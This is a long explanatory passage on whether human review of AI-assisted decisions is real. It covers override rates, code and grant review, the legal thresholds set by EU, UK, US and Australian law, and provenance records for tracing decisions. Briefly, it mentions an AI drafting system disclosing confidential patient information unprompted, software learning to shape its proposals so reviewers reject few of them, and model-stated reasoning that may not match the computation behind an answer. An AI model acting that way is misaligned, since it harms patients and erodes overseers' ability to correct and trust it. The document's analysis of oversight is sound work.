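|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers did as much careful reviewing as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

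It is harder to tell whether this did any damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The results would look the same if reviewers had skipped only safe changes, if reviews had never caught much, or if problems were slow to surface. The data also come from a single company with no limits on its AI spending, where conditions for AI were unusually good.

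Thinner review does not seem to be specific to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organizations. AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, which fits Aghion and Tirole's model, where an overloaded superior has less attention to give to everyone.

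Open-source projects may have even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects approved changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. If reviewers were saving their attention for the riskiest changes, one would expect the opposite.

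### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the software is good, and Aghion and Tirole's model shows why the rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the chance that both people prefer the same one. *E* is the chance that the superior knows the payoffs, and she overrules a proposal only if she knows them and disagrees. The override rate is *E*(1 − α), and the share of proposals that she approves but would have overruled had she known the payoffs is (1 − *E*)(1 − α).

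| Chance she knows the case (*E*) | Chance the proposal is what she would choose (α) | Override rate | Proposals she wrongly lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| 50% | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| 100% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

Three reviewers each reverse one recommendation in fifty. One knows every case, while another knows only one case in ten and approves nine out of ten of the recommendations she should have reversed.

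Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one way to measure real authority, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may not make the proposal. Software can produce the same effect if a company retrains it on past reversals. Its proposals move toward what reviewers accept, so the override rate drops because the reviewers have influence. But a system that has learned the largest refund a reviewer will tolerate also gets few rejections, even though she has lost influence.

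Splitting the reversal rate by type of recommendation shows differences that the overall rate hides. In the grants office, the panel reversed 5% of all drafts, made up of 10 of the 110 that recommended funding and none of the 90 that recommended refusal. Perhaps the software was too generous and never too strict. The panel may also have read the funding drafts more closely because those would cost money.

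To tell whether a panel agrees with the software because the software is good or because the reviewers are inattentive, an office needs experienced staff to read some of the applications in full without seeing the software's recommendations. Suppose they read 100 and disagree with the software on 20. If the panel reversed two of those 20, it caught one in ten of the recommendations it should have questioned. This assumes that the experienced staff are right, which is doubtful for borderline cases, so it makes sense to count only clear disagreements.

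Aghion and Tirole also propose asking whom the decisions benefit and who in the organization gets courted. The second question works well for AI. If applicants hire consultants to write for the ranking system and no longer care who sits on the panel, they believe the system decides.

### Review time, batches and edits

Review time is most informative when it is very short. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per case rules out careful reading in nearly all of them, because nobody can read a medical file that fast. A long review time proves much less, since the reviewer may have opened the file and left it unread. Even a fairly short review can be sound, since an expert may need only twenty seconds to spot a missing signature that settles the case.

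Elapsed time, which is often all that an organization records, is even harder to interpret because it includes waiting. He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were narrower. Slower merging could result from careful reading or a long queue, and faster merging could result from easy changes or no reading.

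A batch approval, in which one click approves many cases, suggests that nobody considered them one by one. But a reviewer might read forty files and then approve them together, and forty identical address changes may not need separate attention. It helps to know whether the reviewer ever removes a case from a batch. If she has approved 300 batches without removing anything, either the batches had very few problems or she wasn't reading them.

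Permission requests from coding agents raise the same problem. An agent may ask a developer to approve sixty commands that only list or read files, then one that deletes a folder. A developer who approves the sixty and rejects the deletion has an approval rate of 98%, and so does one who approves the deletion but accidentally rejects a harmless command. The approval rate mostly reflects how many of the requests were harmless, so one has to look at the dangerous requests separately to learn whether the developer is in control.

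Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, so it measures how far the text a person sent differs from the software's draft. Researchers commonly use it to study AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. Unlike officials reviewing GPS tags, these clinicians could write their own text, so their low use of the drafts is a fairly good sign that they kept control.

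A large edit distance does not show that a clinician corrected the important errors in a draft. Suppose a draft tells a patient "do not stop taking the tablets" when she should stop. Deleting "do not" would fix the instruction by changing only a few characters. A clinician could instead change hundreds of characters by rewriting the greeting and cutting a paragraph of sympathy, and look diligent while leaving the dangerous instruction in place. A draft may also go unedited because it was correct.

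Some serious mistakes in a draft can be corrected with a few words. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a simulation by Tse and colleagues, who had GPT-4 draft replies to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or another representative had written the message, the model identified the writer correctly 76% of the time. Mistaking a mother for her daughter can matter a great deal if the reply mentions something the daughter told her doctor in confidence. In fewer than 1% of cases, the model disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for.

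### Making an approval mean more

Aghion and Tirole mention an exception to their pessimistic result about uninformed superiors. If some projects would lose the superior money and her subordinate can give her evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules those projects out. This lets her block the worst options without knowing which is best. The grants panel could likewise decline to consider any draft that recommends refusal unless it quotes the passages it relies on. Checking a quotation takes seconds, so this is one of the few safeguards that fits within 108 seconds. It would not have uncovered the award on page 31, because a draft can quote accurately and still leave something out.

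Written reasons for acceptance as well as rejection would remove the imbalance that Privacy International criticizes, but they take time to write. Thirty seconds for each of 200 drafts adds up to 100 minutes, more than a quarter of the six hours, and reviewers will soon settle on a stock phrase or have the software write the reasons. In the same 100 minutes, the panel could select 20 acceptances at random and spend five minutes justifying each from the application itself. Reviewers should not know in advance which ones will be selected. A reason that cites a fact missing from the draft is good evidence that the reviewer opened the file.

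Adding a second reader may not improve checking. If two readers each know 10% of the cases, independently of each other, together they know 19%. But in Aghion and Tirole's analysis of multiple superiors, each superior has less reason to investigate when several share the benefit of a good decision. If both readers halve their effort and so know only 5% of the cases each, together they know just under 10%, slightly less than one reader did alone. Two readers should do better than one when a little checking is easy but more of it quickly becomes exhausting.

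The company that He and colleagues studied had in effect added an automated second reader, but human review fell as AI reviews spread, so the software partly replaced the human readers it might have backed up. A second human reader also adds little if both people work from the same AI summary, because they will inherit the same mistakes, so one of them needs to start from the application instead.

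Limiting caseloads directly addresses the shortage of time, and Aghion and Tirole's model can be used to calculate the effect if each draft is treated as a separate subordinate. Because software does not respond to supervision, the total amount of checking worth the reviewer's while is the same however many drafts she receives. Halving her caseload therefore doubles her chance of knowing any one case. If she knows 10% of cases with 200 drafts, she knows 20% with 100 and 50% with 40. With *e* still at 0.9, the software's proposals settle 81%, 72% and 45% of cases. Halving the caseload is expensive and still leaves the software settling most cases.

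He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for review capacity as carefully as for output. They suggest setting targets for the depth of review, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer examine. Similarly, if the grants office's staff can read only 40 drafts properly, the office could choose those 40 partly at random, let the rest take effect under rules that someone has approved, and stop collecting signatures on files that nobody has time to read. It would miss the occasional mistake that a panel member catches while skimming, but applicants would at least know how the office had handled their case.

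## When does the law treat an AI output as the decision?

Many legal duties apply only if AI made the decision or did enough to shape it. When AI's role meets that threshold, an organization may owe a rejected applicant a notice, an explanation or a new review by a person that it might not owe for the same refusal otherwise. The threshold therefore determines which decisions an organization has to trace.

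A software inventory is a poor guide to those decisions. In *Project Zero for AI Governance* (2026), the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes a customer-support department where one tool drafts replies, another picks high-priority customers and a third issues refunds. The company may not consider these a single AI system, but together they determine who gets what. The firm advises companies to map where AI makes or influences decisions, starting with regulated fields such as lending and hiring.

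Lawmakers have mainly taken two approaches: some rules exempt a decision if a person was genuinely involved in it, while others cover a decision if the software's output influenced the result, however carefully a person reviewed it.

### A credit score as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a narrow reading, it would not cover a lender whose staff sign every refusal.

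The EU's Court of Justice rejected a narrow reading of "decision" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

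The court set three conditions for Article 22 to apply, which are that there is a decision, that it rests solely on automated processing, and that it significantly affects the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

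The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as the decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the score works.

The ruling has serious consequences for a score's producer because Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Each exception requires safeguards.

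A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding about what lenders do with it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The finding is also about how often lenders' decisions match the score, so, like a low override rate, it cannot by itself show whether a bank relies on the score or merely agrees with it.

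The ruling's reach is less clear when one organization both runs the software and signs the refusal. The gap that worried the court would be smaller, since the applicant could ask that organization about both the software and the refusal. But the software's output could be just as decisive.

### How much human involvement is enough?

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. EU data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an organization cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Routinely applying automated profiles without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

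The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar idea into statute. It replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. The Act also relaxed the rules, so organizations may now take most solely automated decisions if they tell the person, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

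California's privacy regulations are more specific about the reviewer. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A Cigna doctor who never opened the patient's file would have had the authority but could not have done the analysis.

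Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that these duties begin on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law, and that the two have "vastly different thresholds". California's rules also bind only businesses covered by its privacy act, so many automated systems will fall outside them. In September 2026 the state separately banned firing decisions made by AI alone, which leaves open what a manager must do before clicking "confirm" for the decision to count as hers.

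### A letter that nobody decided to send

A lack of human judgment gives the affected person more protection under these privacy laws, but an Australian case shows that it can also leave them with less.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter from the tax office giving a lump sum to settle his debt, including interest. He paid it, but the office later said it had never agreed to cancel the remaining interest. An official had entered information into a computer system, which generated the letter from a template, and he had not checked the text before it went out.

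Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the letter was not a decision to cancel the interest. They reasoned that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process, followed by some outward expression of that conclusion, and nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to adapt as governments automate, and that it would be unfair to let an agency disown a letter that looked like a decision.

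The majority's reasoning is attractive because otherwise a typing error could cancel a large debt. But it puts the risk of errors in the agency's software on the person who relied on its output. In some areas, such as certain visa decisions, Australia's Parliament has dealt with the problem by legislating that a computer's decision counts as the official's own.

### Hiring software and its vendors

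New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" discretionary decisions about hiring or promotion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies only on the software's score, classification or ranking, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Employers that use such software must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates.

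An employer that says it weighs a score equally with an interview is outside these rules, even if the score decided who got an interview. This may matter because recommendations swayed participants' choices in Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment, even though participants were free to ignore them.

Discrimination law has no such threshold, so a court can apply it to screening that an employer leaves to a vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used software from Workday, and every one rejected him. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions, much as SCHUFA had argued about its lenders.

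In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the core of *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated to its tools the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after Mobley applied, which made it plausible that no person had been involved. Lin distinguished Workday's tools from software, such as a spreadsheet, that only carries out an employer's own criteria. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

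These rulings show that a vendor cannot rely on its customer's formal authority to get such a case dismissed at the start. They were based on Mobley's allegations and did not establish that Workday's tools discriminated.

### Colorado asks whether the output mattered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026).

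An AI output has material influence on a decision when it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Unlike in the UK or California, human review in Colorado does not take a decision outside the law. It is something an organization owes after a bad outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, gives an example involving grants toward the cost of buying a home. Software finds that an applicant's income is above the $75,000 limit, and an employee reviews the result. The organization must still explain the refusal and disclose the software's role. In another example, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview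 and owes each of the other 77 information about the software.

The statute has looser rules for summaries and routing. It excludes a tool used "solely" to summarize, draft or route information for human review of administrative processing. A separate exclusion covers summaries only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The draft given to the grants panel contained the false claim that an applicant had never managed a large award. That claim was an inference, so the second exclusion would not apply if the error led to the refusal. An organization that wanted to avoid the law would cite the first exclusion, which has no such condition, and argue that it had used the tool only to summarize.

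The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state adopted rules implementing the act on November 19, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement while a lawsuit continues. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the dispute began in April 2026, when a large AI developer challenged the original law and the US Justice Department intervened in support of the developer.

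### The grants office under each test

The applicants to the grants office as first described are organizations. Article 22, the UK provisions, and the California and Colorado rules all protect individuals, so none of them would apply, even though 800 applications went unopened. Colorado's law would also not cover a public grants office. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the Department of Law says the act does not apply to state and local governments.

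To compare the thresholds, suppose that a private office uses the same process to choose among 1,000 individuals, and ignore the limits on which sectors each law covers. These are the likely results:

| Test | 800 refusals from a signed list | 200 cases that went to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Covered | Depends on how strongly the panel draws on the drafts |
| UK | Covered, unless signing the list was meaningful involvement | Outside if panel members really assessed the cases |
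| California | Covered, because nobody analyzed the output | Outside if members analyzed drafts with other relevant information |
| New York City (for hiring) | Covered, because rank was the only criterion | Covered only if the draft outweighed everything else or overruled it |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered, except perhaps the 10 reversals |
| Australia (*Pintarich*) | Probably a decision, because someone decided to refuse the whole list | A decision |

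The office would have a weak defense under the GDPR if it argued that people designed the process behind the 800 refusals by choosing the criteria and the cut-off. That is a fair point about real authority, but the regulation's own example of a solely automated decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application, where a person presumably also chose the threshold.

The Australian test produces the oddest result. If the office let the software send the refusals without anyone signing the list, the other tests would apply at least as clearly as before, but under the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning the office might have made no decision for a court to review.

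Most of the disagreement is about the panel's cases. All 90 drafts that recommended refusal ended in refusal, which fits the SCHUFA court's phrase "in almost all cases" but does not prove that members relied on the drafts. Under the UK and California tests, the office would have to show what members did during their 108 seconds per draft.

Colorado's law does not require that inquiry in most cases, because a recommendation that the panel accepted will usually have affected the outcome. The ten applicants the panel rejected against the software's advice are harder to classify. They made the shortlist because of the ranking, but the panel rejected them for its own reasons.

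A legal test that covers more decisions can impose lighter duties. The EU prohibits covered decisions unless an exception applies. Colorado requires notice, a chance to correct personal data and, on request, human review if it is "commercially reasonable". If all 800 applicants asked for review and each review took 15 minutes, the office would need 200 hours. It might refuse because of the cost, but the adopted rules would require it to support that claim with specific evidence.

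### Can an organization classify itself out?

Each of these thresholds depends on facts that the organization knows best. An employer decides privately whether its software "substantially" assists its hiring decisions, and an applicant who receives an ordinary rejection cannot check that judgment.

The evidence from New York City supports this objection. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues examined the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Some employers without a published audit may have used no such software, while others may have concluded that theirs fell below the threshold or ignored the law. A missing audit looks the same in all three cases, which is what the title refers to.

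New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

Regulators have responded partly by narrowing the ways an organization can avoid having an AI output treated as its decision. The EU guidelines address fabricated human involvement, and California sets requirements for reviewers. Colorado has also addressed the burden of proof. In August, the state asked the public to help it choose between two tests of influence, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The October draft settled on one closer to California's but added a rebuttable presumption,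 according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). Such a presumption treats the output as influential in specified circumstances unless the organization proves otherwise, so the organization can no longer settle the matter with a doubtful classification of its own.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted the presumption narrowed to match the statute. Crenshaw (2026) also argued on its behalf, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that several of the draft's provisions go further than the legislature did. Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules. The Chamber's case is weaker against having any presumption at all, since the statute expressly lets the attorney general use presumptions to clarify "materially influence". Its worry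 about breadth is more reasonable, because people will stop reading the notices if nearly every use of software triggers one.

A presumption also has little effect unless someone investigates. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure and review duties, and individuals gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company notified of a fixable violation generally has 60 days to correct it, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

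## How can the origin of a decision be recorded as data?

Whether a law covers a refusal often depends on how much software shaped the decision, and an organization can show this only if it recorded how it reached that decision. The grants office keeps this information in separate places. Its ranking software stores a list, its document system stores the drafts, and the minutes of the panel's meeting list the applications it refused. Nobody can trace an application from the list to the minutes unless the office also records how these documents connect.

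Scientists keep provenance records of where data came from and which steps processed it, so that others can reproduce their computations. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed that organizations do the same for decisions, including the choices people made while designing the system. They compared this to following a component through a supply chain.

Explaining a model is different from recording a decision's provenance. An explanation of the office's ranking model might show that a missing budget lowers an application's rank, but not that this applicant did send a budget, as a scanned page that another program turned into blank text before the ranking began. A provenance record could lead an investigator to the blank text, but it would not show how heavily the model weighs budgets. Singh and colleagues therefore see the two as complementary, with an auditor following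 the record to the step where something went wrong and examining the model if the fault lies there. They add that the law usually requires less than a full account of a model's workings, such as which organizations took part and broadly what they did with the data.

Software can also use provenance records before a decision, for example to discard expired data or to withhold someone's data from a model unless that person has agreed to solely automated decisions. Singh and colleagues argued for this but did not build a system to test it.

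### Entities, activities and agents

The most widely used vocabulary for such records comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from W3C, the consortium that sets technical standards for the web. It describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term "agent" includes people and organizations as well as running software, so it is much broader here than in "AI agent".

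Five relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning | In the grants office |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Drafting used the application |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | Drafting produced the draft |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came out of another | The edited assessment came out of the draft |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity and some responsibility for it | The officer did the editing |
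| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another, who keeps some responsibility | The officer acted for the head of grants |

The names are in the past tense because the model describes what happened, not what a procedure says should happen.

Derivation is the hardest of the five to record correctly. An activity can use one entity and produce another without the second being derived from the first. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. The standard does not specify how to decide whether a derivation took place, and leaves that to whoever keeps the record.

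### One refusal as a graph

Consider the applicant whose larger award was on page 31 under its former name. Suppose the software ranked this application 140th, and that a grants officer now edits each draft before the panel meets. The main path to the refusal looks like this, with each activity next to an arrow and the responsible agent in brackets:

```
application
   ↓  ranking         (AI system)
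ranked list
   ↓  drafting        (AI system, which also used the application)
AI draft
   ↓  editing         (grants officer)
edited assessment
   ↓  panel meeting   (panel)
refusal
```

The arrows follow the order of events. The links in a PROV record run the other way, from each result back to what it came from. In W3C's notation, the editing step takes five statements:

```
used(editing, ai_draft)
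wasGeneratedBy(edited_assessment, editing)
wasDerivedFrom(edited_assessment, ai_draft)
wasAssociatedWith(editing, officer)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer, head_of_grants, editing)
```

Programmers can record these relations with existing tools such as prov, a Python library that has a function for each relation.

The ranking step used all 1,000 applications, so it is larger than it looks in the diagram. The office can record the applications once as a "collection", an entity with members. It can also attach a "plan", W3C's term for the steps an agent intends to follow, containing the ranking criteria and the cut-off at 200. A plan is itself an entity with a history, so an investigator could trace the cut-off back to the person who chose it. This matters most for the 800 unopened applications, because their path runs straight from the ranked list to a signed list of refusals, and the plan may be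 the only place where a person influenced the result.

### Finding who authorized a step

The office can search the graph to find out who authorized a step. A program starts at the activity, finds the agents associated with it, and follows the actedOnBehalfOf links from each agent until there are no more. For the editing step, it would go from the officer to the head of grants and then to the director.

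Suppose the head of grants approved the software for ranking, and a later update added a drafting feature that staff simply began to use. The delegation link between the AI system and the head of grants names only ranking, so a search on the drafting step stops at the AI system. A manager can then ask whether anyone authorized the drafting without recording it. However, W3C makes naming the activity in a delegation link optional. If the office had left it out, the approval for ranking would appear to cover drafting too.

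The search identifies formal authority but not each party's share of the responsibility. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of a department, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but the record doesn't show to what degree.

### Finding a human-written assessment

The office may also want to know whether the refusal derives from any assessment written by a person. A program follows the derivation links back from the refusal and collects every assessment it reaches. It then finds the activity that produced each assessment and checks whether the associated agent is a person.

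In this case the search finds the edited assessment, which the officer produced, so the answer is yes. The answer would still be yes if she had only corrected the spelling. W3C defines a subtype of derivation called a revision, in which the new entity contains substantial content from the original. If the office marks her edit as a revision, a stricter search can exclude any assessment that revises a text written by software, and the answer becomes no.

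The stricter search can also be unfair to the officer, because her text might count as a revision even if she kept only two paragraphs of background and rewrote the whole judgment. Storing both versions lets someone read them side by side, which is more reliable than measuring the edit distance.

Careless recording can make either search unreliable. W3C makes it optional to state whether an agent is a person, an organization or software, and in the prov library a programmer has to add that label separately. Without the label, the program cannot determine whether a person or a machine wrote the draft. Software also often runs under an employee's login, and a simple log would then list the officer as the draft's producer. W3C allows several agents per activity, each with a role, so the office can list the AI system as the writer and the officer as the logged-in user.

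If the office records that the panel "used" the original application whenever the file is attached to the agenda, the graph will contain a second path to the refusal that bypasses the AI draft. Under W3C's definition, use begins when an activity starts to utilize an entity, so an attachment that nobody opened has not been used.

### Prompts and responses

PROV dates from 2013 and suits any subject, so it has no specific terms for a prompt or a language model. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this extension, an AI agent runs a tool, which may call a model one or more times. For each call, the record includes the prompt, the model's name, provider and settings, and the response, which it attributes to the agent.

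The stored prompt would help explain the page 31 error. If the drafting software cuts long documents after 30 pages, the prompt would end before the award, and the cut would have caused the error. If page 31 is in the prompt, the model received the information and misread it. The basic PROV record would be the same in both cases, because drafting used the application in each.

Souza and colleagues developed their extension for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part in layers. A physics model predicts the results of different settings for the next layers, another program scores the options, and an AI agent uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one. Each choice affects the next, so an early mistake can spread through a print that can have thousands of layers.

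They describe five searches for this workflow. One traces a surprising choice back to the prompt and response behind it. Another starts from a faulty choice and looks back for the cause and forward for the results it affected. Once the grants office discovered the confusion over names, it would need the forward search to find every draft that the same version of the software had written and every refusal that resulted from those drafts.

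The evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the searches ran on a workflow that imitated the real one. Souza and colleagues do not report how much the recording slowed it. Their extension links a whole campaign of work to a person or an organization, but they do not describe a delegation link from the AI agent to whoever authorized it. An office that adopted the extension would have to add PROV's delegation link before it could search for that person.

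### Support and contradiction

Even a complete record of prompts would not show that the draft's claim was false. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing AI agents, defines nine relations for this kind of record. Seven keep or refine relations in PROV. The other two, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV because they compare the content of two texts, whereas PROV describes how things came about.

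The sentence "The applicant has not managed an award of this size before" influenced the panel. It derives from the application, but page 31 contradicts it. Wang and colleagues insist on separating influence from support, because false information can cause an action without justifying it. A graph with only PROV's relations would show an unbroken path from the application to the refusal, but not that the path includes a mistake.

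Someone has to add the contradiction, though. Wang and colleagues sort links by origin. Software can log some links as a step happens, such as which file a tool opened. People or models infer others afterwards by judging the content. An AI agent can also declare a link itself, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the weakest kind because the source may not support the claim. Links that record support or contradiction are always either inferred or declared. A checking program that does not know about the change of name would compare the sentence with page 31, treat the two names as different organizations, and miss the contradiction for the same reason that the drafting software made the error.

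The same caution applies when Souza and colleagues retrieve a model's response to understand the reasoning behind a choice. Wang and colleagues point out that a model's stated reasoning is text it wrote, not an observation of the computation that produced the answer, so it can cite a passage that did not affect the answer.

### One form for every decision

A graph can grow in any direction, which makes it flexible but hard to check for completeness. The alternative is a fixed form that an organization fills in for each decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes one called the Decision Event Schema. It brings together four layers that organizations usually log separately: the predictions of models, the evaluation of rules and policies, the connections between systems, and governance information such as human overrides.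 The form has six groups of fields:

| Field group | What it holds | Example from the page 31 refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs with their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision | The application file |
| Decision logic | The rules or model, the output and any alternatives | Model version; "refuse" |
| Decision boundary | Earlier decisions that fed in and later systems that rely on this one | The rank of 140; the letter system |
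| Quality indicators | Confidence, missing or outdated inputs, level of risk | High confidence |
| Human override record | Whether a person changed the output, who and why | No override |
| Temporal metadata | Time, place in the sequence, link to the previous record | Date and record number |

Solozobov requires only ten fields in every record: the schema version, an identifier for the decision, its type, the type of logic, the output, whether a person overrode it, the time, a sequence number, the link to the previous record, and the level of evidence. The level is "lightweight" for a record with little more than these ten fields, "sampled" for one that adds the inputs and an abbreviated account of the logic, and "full" for one with all six groups.

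None of the ten fields names a person. A name and a reason become compulsory if somebody overrides the software or if the organization labels the logic as a human decision. If the grants office labels the refusal as a model's inference, with no override, the record can pass every check without naming anyone on the panel. The "hybrid" label doesn't help, because it covers mixtures of models, rules and policies, not of software and people.

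The office could solve this by keeping separate records of the software's recommendation and the panel's decision, and listing the first as an input to the second. The panel would then have to name a decider and give a reason even when it agreed with the software, which would take up some of its reviewing time.

The schema fits drafts less well than ranks. Solozobov excludes generative systems that produce open-ended output, so the schema can record the recommendation "refuse" but was not designed to record the page of argument accompanying it.

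The schema is one independent researcher's proposal, and he assessed it by analysis, without deploying it. He compared it with more than 25 existing formats and found that only his covered all four layers. That shows a gap between existing tools, but he chose the four layers himself, so the comparison gives little evidence of whether an office would find the schema usable.

### What recording costs

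Solozobov estimates that a lightweight record takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes. Full records for all 1,000 applications would take up at most 20 megabytes. A card company that screens ten million payments a day would need up to 200 gigabytes a day for full records, or up to 5 gigabytes for lightweight ones.

In one published test of a system that links its records in sequence, a single process handled about 130 records a second. Solozobov guesses that full records would cut the rate to between 3 and 13. At three a second, the grants office would finish recording its decisions in under six minutes. The card company averages about 116 decisions a second, so it would need roughly 10 to 40 processes running in parallel, or a faster method. The rates for full records are extrapolated from other people's tests, since nobody had measured the schema itself.

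High-volume organizations will therefore keep full records for only some decisions. Solozobov suggests choosing them by risk and by warning signs such as low confidence. Each record includes its level of detail, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from one with missing data. But a confident mistake, like the draft's claim about the award, triggers no warning. Unless the organization treats the decision as high-stakes, it would keep the shortest record for the kind of error that is hardest to notice. Keeping full records for a random share of routine decisions would catch some of these errors.

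The method of capture also affects what an organization misses. Singh and colleagues distinguish disclosed capture, where programmers write the recording into an application, from observed capture, where the operating system or platform records data moving between applications. Suppose the officer pastes part of an application into a public chatbot and copies the answer into her assessment. Disclosed capture in the grants software would log an ordinary edit by a person, while observed capture might detect that text was sent to the chatbot. But observed capture also collects a huge amount of irrelevant detail, and on an employee's computer it amounts to surveillance. Neither method records what she was thinking, so Singh and colleagues expect organizations to combine them with notes that people enter by hand.

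### Making later changes visible

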